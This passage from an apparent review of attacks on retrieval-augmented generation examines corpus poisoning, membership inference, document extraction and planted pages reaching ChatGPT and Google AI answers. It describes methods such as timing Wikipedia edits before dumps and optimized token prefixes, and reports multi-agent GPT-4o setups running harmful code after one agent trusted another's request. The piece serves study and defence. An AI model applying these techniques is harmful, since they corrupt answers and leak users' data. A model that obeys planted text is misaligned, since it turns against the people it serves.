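An attacker who relies on an agent also has less control over the query's wording. The agent might paraphrase the attacker's text, check the claim elsewhere or ignore it. A false name could still reach the query because the agent has to repeat it to search for it, but an optimized string of odd tokens probably would not. The attacker must also get the agent to retrieve the first page. With an agent, planting a document can also influence the query, so an attacker may not have to choose between the two methods.

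### When the user is the attacker

People who attack a RAG system through their own account can write any query. They can add an optimized suffix, repeat a question a hundred times or paste in a whole document. Since they receive the answer, they usually want information from the system.

Some attackers want to extract documents. They write a query that resembles the material they want, so that the retriever selects it, and ask the generator to reproduce what it has received. They can work through a corpus by changing the subject each time. Ward and Harguess discuss this threat under disclosure of confidential information. GGPP's kind of search could help because it can steer a query toward a chosen passage, but a plain question on the right subject may be enough.

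Other attackers want to find out whether a particular document is in the corpus, which is called membership inference. A publisher might want to know whether a company has indexed its articles, or a stranger might want to know whether a clinic's system holds a certain person's record. The attacker asks about a detail that only this document contains. Suppose the query and the document both have the embedding (1, 0), and k = 1. If the document is in the corpus, it scores 1.00 and the retriever passes it to the generator. If not, the retriever returns passage A, which scores 0.96 but lacks the detail. The attacker can't see the scores and has to judge from the answer. A correct answer isn't proof, because the generator may have learned the detail in training or guessed it. Asking about several obscure details makes a lucky guess less likely.

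An attacker can also use their own queries to prepare an attack on other users, as in CorruptRAG and InceptionRAG. Those users still write the queries that return the misleading answers.

How much a user can extract depends on what their account can search. If everyone shares one corpus, an ordinary account may be enough to reach confidential material. Microsoft 365 Copilot instead searches with the permissions of the person who asks, so an attacker using their own account would find only the documents that account can open. To search a colleague's mailbox, they would need to run the query in the colleague's session, which the SearchLeak link did with one click.

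## Whether poisoning the documents is easier in deployed systems

An outsider who can't change the query may still be able to add a document, and many researchers therefore treat corpus poisoning as the realistic way to attack a RAG system. But a query that is out of reach doesn't make the corpus open. A planted document has to get into the corpus, reach the top k and change the answer:

P(answer changed) = P(in corpus) × P(retrieved, if in corpus) × P(changed, if retrieved)

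In most experiments, the researchers add the poisoned documents themselves, which sets the first factor, the probability of getting a document in, to 1. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't measure how hard that step is.

Protecting the query has little effect on any of the three factors. Logins, encryption and approved wording ensure that the retriever receives the question the user asked, which is the question the planted document was written for.

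### Three kinds of corpus

Zou and colleagues say an attacker could poison the documents by editing Wikipedia, publishing fake news or a malicious website, or planting texts in a company's private collection as an insider.

| Corpus | Who can add text | What may stop the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Open web index | anyone with a website | the search engine may not index the page or rank it highly |
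| Editable wiki | almost anyone | other editors may remove the text within minutes |
| Closed company archive | staff, and outsiders whose messages the system indexes | access controls |

The archive is the hardest to classify. If only staff can write to it, an outsider can't reach the query or the documents, though an insider may be able to reach both. But many archives hold text from outside, such as customers' emails. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang, Bao and colleagues, cites EchoLeak, an attack that used a poisoned email to extract sensitive data without the victim doing anything. If an assistant searches an employee's inbox, anyone who knows the employee's address can add a document to that inbox by sending an email, even if the company regards its data as private.

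Poisoning the corpus is clearly easier than changing the query when the corpus includes public pages or messages from outsiders, but not clearly easier when a few trusted people maintain the corpus.

### Where the 6.5% estimate comes from

To show that access to a corpus is realistic, Zou and colleagues cite a finding that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The finding comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), a study of attacks on model training data. The study estimates how many malicious edits would get into the copies of Wikipedia that developers download, not how many would last on the website.

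Wikipedia makes a full copy of its English edition, called a dump, on the 1st and 20th of each month. If the dump copies a page just before an editor removes a false statement, it keeps the statement. The attacker therefore has to make the edit shortly before the copying, and the timing is predictable because the copying programs go through the articles in order at a steady speed. The expected time for article i is

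t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

where t_0 is the start of the current dump and "prev" marks the times for the previous one. If the last dump reached an article 5 hours and 20 minutes after it started, the next should take about as long to reach it. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time, which was itself uncertain by up to 27 minutes on average.

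The researchers also examined 18 months of edits to see how quickly editors undo changes. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They combined the two results in

A(a) = (1/|D|) Σ (1 − r_i)(1 − l_i)

where D is the set of articles and a shifts the time of the edit. The term r_i is the chance that an editor removes the edit before the dump copies article i, and l_i is 1 if the edit might come too late. An edit made an hour ahead counts for about 0.32, and one that might be late counts for nothing. The best choice of a gives 0.065.

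The 6.5% is a cautious estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit to an average article gets into the dump. Zou and colleagues leave out the timing, which makes it sound as if an attacker could rewrite 6.5% of the encyclopedia. The original researchers made no edits, and they expect bans and limits on editing speed to keep real attackers below this rate. But they assumed a single attempt per article, and an attacker could try again. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

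The estimate applies to RAG systems that build their corpus from a dump, as Lewis and colleagues did. CorruptRAG, which needs only one planted text, succeeded on at least 89% of Natural Questions queries in its template version. Multiplying that rate by 0.065 gives a chance of about 6% for one attempt. The false text would also disappear when the operator loaded a newer dump, unless the attacker succeeded again. A system that reads the live site would be exposed only until someone reverted the edit. Many of the planted texts in these experiments begin with a copy of the question, which would look odd in an encyclopedia article and probably attract an editor's attention.

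Zou and colleagues argue that a few edits to Wikipedia would be enough. The attack does need only a few texts, but those edits have to survive, so each edit's chance of surviving matters more than the size of Wikipedia.

### Planted pages in AI search

Text from the open web has already reached AI answers. In the best-known early case, in 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of its search results, suggested putting glue on pizza, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. The joke's author was not trying to mislead a search engine, but a planted page could reach an answer the same way.

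Thomas Germain tested document poisoning on deployed systems for the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026). He published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at competitive hot dog eating, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) lists the case as an AI incident because the false claims reached users.

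In a similar test, the blogger lilyraynyc posted an article about an invented update to Google's search system. The blogger reports in *The AI Slop Loop* that AI Overviews confirmed the update, although the blogger's site was the only source for it. AI Overviews also repeated a made-up detail about pizza from the article and connected it to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT gave the false information too. Search Engine Journal dates the planted article to January 2026.

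Companies have stronger motives than journalists to manipulate AI answers. The BBC's *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026) reports that answers about health and personal finance have been manipulated, and that Google and other AI companies are trying to fix the problem. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, the subjects included medical supplements and retirement. In CleanTechnica's *hacking ai in simple ways to spread misinformation* (2026), the search consultant Harpreet Chatha says that a company can publish a list of the best waterproof shoes, put its own brand first, and expect Google and ChatGPT to cite the page.

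These cases show that outsiders can get false pages into deployed systems with no special access and no optimized text. They don't give a success rate, because nobody counted the planted pages that failed. The two tests were also unusually easy, because almost no other pages covered hot-dog-eating journalists or an update that never happened. A planted page about waterproof shoes, Chatha's example, would face plenty of competition, but that example is an expert's opinion and not a measurement.

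### Getting the document retrieved

Chang and colleagues found the opposite in the laboratory. They took 100 queries from each of 11 standard search collections, which cover subjects such as news, finance and medicine, and planted one malicious text for each query. Texts with no special preparation never reached the top five results, whatever the size of the corpus.

Much of the difference comes from their malicious text, which was a general instruction to give a fixed answer and didn't mention the subject of any query. An embedding model is unlikely to place such a text near a question about mortgages or vitamins. The result shows that a bare instruction won't be retrieved by luck, but it is little evidence about a false article on the right subject. When Zou and colleagues planted false claims without a copy of the question, the retriever still found about half of them on Natural Questions.

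To get past this barrier, Chang and colleagues put a short string of optimized tokens in front of the instruction. They searched for the string using an embedding service open to any customer, so they didn't need the model's parameters. Ten tokens or fewer brought the text into the top five results for nearly every query on seven of the 11 collections. On harder collections such as MS MARCO, about 15 tokens typically did so for more than 80% of queries. With an embedding model from OpenAI, the search cost $0.21 per query.

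The attacker still needs to know the target query and have a good idea of which embedding model the system uses. On a collection of financial questions, strings made with a small Qwen model reached the top five for only 10% of queries on OpenAI's model. Strings made with OpenAI's model transferred better, averaging 74%.

Chang and colleagues also tested agents on a collection of real company emails. They wrote ten common questions and planted one email for each. The agents often reworded the question before searching, but the retriever still returned the optimized email almost every time. The planted email led a single GPT-4o agent to run harmful code in 2% to 4% of trials, but this rose to between 72% and 80% when several GPT-4o agents divided the work. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted a request from another agent and never saw the email behind it.

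### Competition from genuine documents

The success of Chang and colleagues' attack depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the query. The number of documents in the corpus made no visible difference. The researchers measured the match by the similarity of the fifth-best genuine document, because with k = 5 a planted text has to beat it. The attack always worked on a medical collection where this similarity averaged about 0.64. On MS MARCO, the similarity averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed.

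Suppose k = 1 and a planted page scores 0.70. If the corpus contains passage A, which scores 0.96, the retriever returns A instead. If nobody has written about the subject and the best genuine passage is B, at 0.60, the retriever returns the planted page, even if the attacker hasn't optimized it. This is probably close to what happened with the hot-dog article.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAG Security Bench, which tests 13 attacks on five question-answering datasets. To measure the effect of competition, it also tests them on two larger versions of each dataset, made by adding more texts that contain the correct answers. The table shows success rates for four of the attacks.

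| Attack | Natural Questions: original | Medium | Large | MS MARCO: original | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| Planted instruction, black-box | 94% | 16% | 8% | 90% | 33% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% | 14% | 0% | 76% | 7% | 2% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% | 50% | 20% | 96% | 66% | 44% |

Attacks that changed most answers on the original datasets changed few on the largest ones. With PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the planted texts' F1 score for retrieval fell from 0.96 to 0.19, so most of the loss came from being crowded out of the results. The rewritten version of CorruptRAG held up best. (The benchmark's summary credits the template version with this, but its own results show the reverse.)

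An operator can't easily copy this protection, because the researchers knew which questions they would ask and added correct texts for each one. An operator would have to add them for every question users might ask. The experiment is more useful for showing which questions are at risk. Many good sources answer a popular factual question, but few or none cover a small company, a new product or a rumour. Published success rates on the original datasets probably overstate the danger for popular questions and may be about right for those with few good sources.

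The benchmark also included more complicated systems, such as ones that search repeatedly, hold a conversation or act as agents. Poisoned texts written for a simple system often worked on these too. These texts were much less effective when the system decided for itself whether to search, because a planted document has no effect unless the system searches. Conversations with several turns also weakened the attacks.

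In Chaudhari and colleagues' earlier tests, Phantom poisoned answers to most queries containing its trigger, but it never succeeded on any dataset in the benchmark, where the retriever hardly ever returned its documents. The setups may differ in ways that favour one result or the other, but the discrepancy suggests that Phantom depends on fairly particular conditions.

### How much of the question the attacker needs

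The attackers in most of these tests know the whole question. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested attacks in which the attacker knows only some of its words. They planted five documents for each query in two small collections, SciFact and NFCorpus, searched the collections using keyword search combined with a simple form of embedding search, and counted how often at least one planted document reached the top ten results.

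The clearest results come from 162 long SciFact queries, each with at least eight meaningful words. Documents containing two randomly chosen words from the query reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words, which made up about 40% of the query on average, they reached it 89.5% of the time. On NFCorpus, two words were enough for 84.8% of queries, but most of its queries contain no more than two meaningful words, so the attacker usually knew every meaningful word in the query.

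An attacker who can guess the main words of a question may therefore not need the exact wording. But the two collections hold only 5,183 and 3,633 documents, and in a larger one a planted document would compete with more genuine documents on a widely covered subject. Sung and colleagues also measured only retrieval. Even when the planted documents contained the full query, the top ten results included a relevant genuine document for 54.7% of SciFact queries, so the generator could often have found the right answer.

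### Combining keyword and embedding search

Many systems add keyword search to embedding search to get better results. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested whether this also stops poisoned documents. He scored each document d for a query q by

score(q, d) = α v(q, d) + (1 − α) b(q, d)

where v is the embedding score and b the keyword score, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight α sets how much the embedding counts.

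Suppose α = 0.7. A planted passage optimized only for its embedding has v = 1.00 but shares few words with the query, so b = 0.10 and its total is 0.73. A genuine passage with v = 0.96 and b = 0.80 totals 0.91 and ranks higher. If the planted passage also contains all the words of the query, its b and its total both rise to 1.00.

Thornton's attack used two planted documents that work together. In a collection of 67,941 posts from a computer security website, embedding search alone returned both documents in the top five results for 38% of 50 attacks. Combining it with keyword search reduced this to 0%. Adding keywords to the planted documents didn't help the attacker in any of 25 variations.

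Thornton then optimized the documents for both kinds of search at once, and the retriever returned both documents in all 25 attacks. He reports success rates of only 20% to 44% and concludes that combined search still makes attacks much harder. But these rates count an attack as successful only if the documents also stay hidden, appearing for fewer than 30% of ordinary queries. By the same measure, the original attack succeeded only 6% of the time on embedding search alone. So the 20% to 44% does not show an improvement on the 38%, which counts only retrieval. Thornton also tested the stronger attack on a sample of only 2,000 posts, so the comparison is rough in any case.

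Sung and colleagues' results support this. Their system combined both kinds of search, and documents that contained the full query still reached the top ten for every SciFact query. Adding keyword search seems to stop texts optimized only for their embedding, such as HotFlip's gibberish, but it offers little protection against documents that use the words of the question, as PoisonedRAG's do. MIRAGE's fluent documents also lost very little effectiveness when the retriever added keyword search.

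### Filters and ranking checks

A filter is meant to remove planted documents before they reach the generator. Because many attacks copy the query into the document, Sung and colleagues tested a rule that rejects any document containing too large a share of the query's words, with rare words counting for more. A threshold of 95% removed every document that contained the full query.

But good documents also contain the words of the question. Sung and colleagues measured search quality on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The 95% threshold lowered quality on unpoisoned collections from 0.465 to 0.440 for SciFact and from 0.267 to 0.134 for NFCorpus. It also missed most poisoned SciFact documents built from only four of the query's words. A 40% threshold caught nearly all of these but lowered search quality on SciFact to 0.082.

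Chang and colleagues' optimized texts at first looked unusual to filters that check for improbable wording, but a simple change made them look more ordinary than genuine documents. Randomly hiding some of a document's words did not work as a defense either.

Ranking checks examine how the retriever scores documents rather than their content. A planted passage often matches the question much more closely than the other passages do. If one planted passage scores 1.00 and four genuine ones score about 0.80, a check can detect the gap, but there is no gap if all five passages are planted and score about 1.00.

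Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran PoisonedRAG on 100 questions from HotpotQA and set their detectors to raise false alarms on about 1% of ordinary questions. With one planted passage, a detector that looks for score gaps caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's target. With five, it caught none of the 96 such answers, so testing it only against single passages would have made it look almost perfect.

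Thornton's best detector compares how often a document appears for sensitive queries and for ordinary ones. A document that appears for nine sensitive queries and one ordinary query scores 0.9, which is suspicious. The detector needs a record of past queries, so it can't catch a document the first time someone retrieves it. With one false alarm per 10,000 retrievals, it found 66.7% of the planted documents in a Wikipedia collection but only 16.7% of those among the computer security posts, where genuine documents also discuss attacks.

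Some systems rearrange the results to make them more varied. In Sung and colleagues' tests, this didn't reduce the share of queries that retrieved a planted text, although it might be expected to break up a group of similar planted texts.

### Combining answers from separate documents

Another approach limits the effect of planted documents that get through. RobustRAG has the generator answer from each passage, or small group of passages, separately and then combines the answers. If five passages are retrieved (k = 5) and one is planted, the false answer may appear once and the correct one up to four times, but if three are planted, the false answer can become the final answer.

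The approach depends on several of the retrieved passages containing the right answer, and often they don't. In the CorruptRAG tests, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant for most of the sampled questions, so there might be few passages to contradict even one planted passage. The approach also gives worse answers to questions that need facts from several documents, as seen in the InceptionRAG tests.

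TrustRAG first filters out suspicious passages, then has the generator compare the rest with what it learned in training and resolve any conflicts. This could help with established facts, but a generator can't check recent news or a company's internal figures this way. According to Sung and colleagues, ReliabilityRAG relies instead on signals of each document's reliability and offers some guarantees of robustness. Such signals might help most on the web, where an established newspaper and a new personal blog differ in ways their text doesn't show.

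### What the attack success rate hides

How well these defences work depends on how the researchers count success. Dahal and Xiong saved four answers to each question: with and without planted passages, and with and without a defence. This allowed them to count the false answers that a defence prevents (P) and those that it introduces (J). The net benefit is

N = P − J

On HotpotQA with one planted passage, an adapted version of TrustRAG prevented 20 answers containing the attacker's target but introduced 20 others, so the net reduction, N, was 0. Counting only prevented attacks would have credited the defense with stopping a third of the 60 successful attacks.

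But the count was misleading because any answer that mentioned the target was scored as a success, even if it rejected the target. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 answers that had changed, they confirmed 16 of the preventions and only six of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the system had mentioned the false answer while questioning it.

A language model therefore judged whether each answer endorsed the target. The table shows the results for 100 Natural Questions queries with one planted passage each. The RobustRAG and TrustRAG rows are for adapted versions of those defences.

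| Defence | Answers that mention the target | Answers judged to endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |
| An instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence | 70 | 55 |

RobustRAG looks slightly better than TrustRAG by the first count and clearly worse by the second. The instruction to be careful made results worse by both counts, so an operator can't assume a cautious prompt is harmless. Planting five passages widened the gap between the two defences. Among questions where the judge reached a clear verdict for both, the system endorsed the false answer 57% of the time with RobustRAG and 3% with TrustRAG.

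This affects how to read the results for PoisonedRAG and later attacks, many of which count any answer that contains the target as a success. Some of those answers may have rejected the target, and others may have contained it even without an attack, as 17 of the 100 HotpotQA answers did before Dahal and Xiong planted anything. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 64 of the 69 answers where it gave a definite verdict on whether the answer endorsed the target, but it was uncertain about another 26.

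TrustRAG's low endorsement rate may also come with less definite answers to ordinary questions. Dahal and Xiong asked 200 ordinary questions from each dataset with no planted passages. The judge couldn't tell whether TrustRAG's answer was correct for 139 of the Natural Questions queries, compared with 66 with no defence. Some of these answers may have been right but vague. A system that avoids committing to an answer resists false documents better but is less useful to people who ask it ordinary questions.
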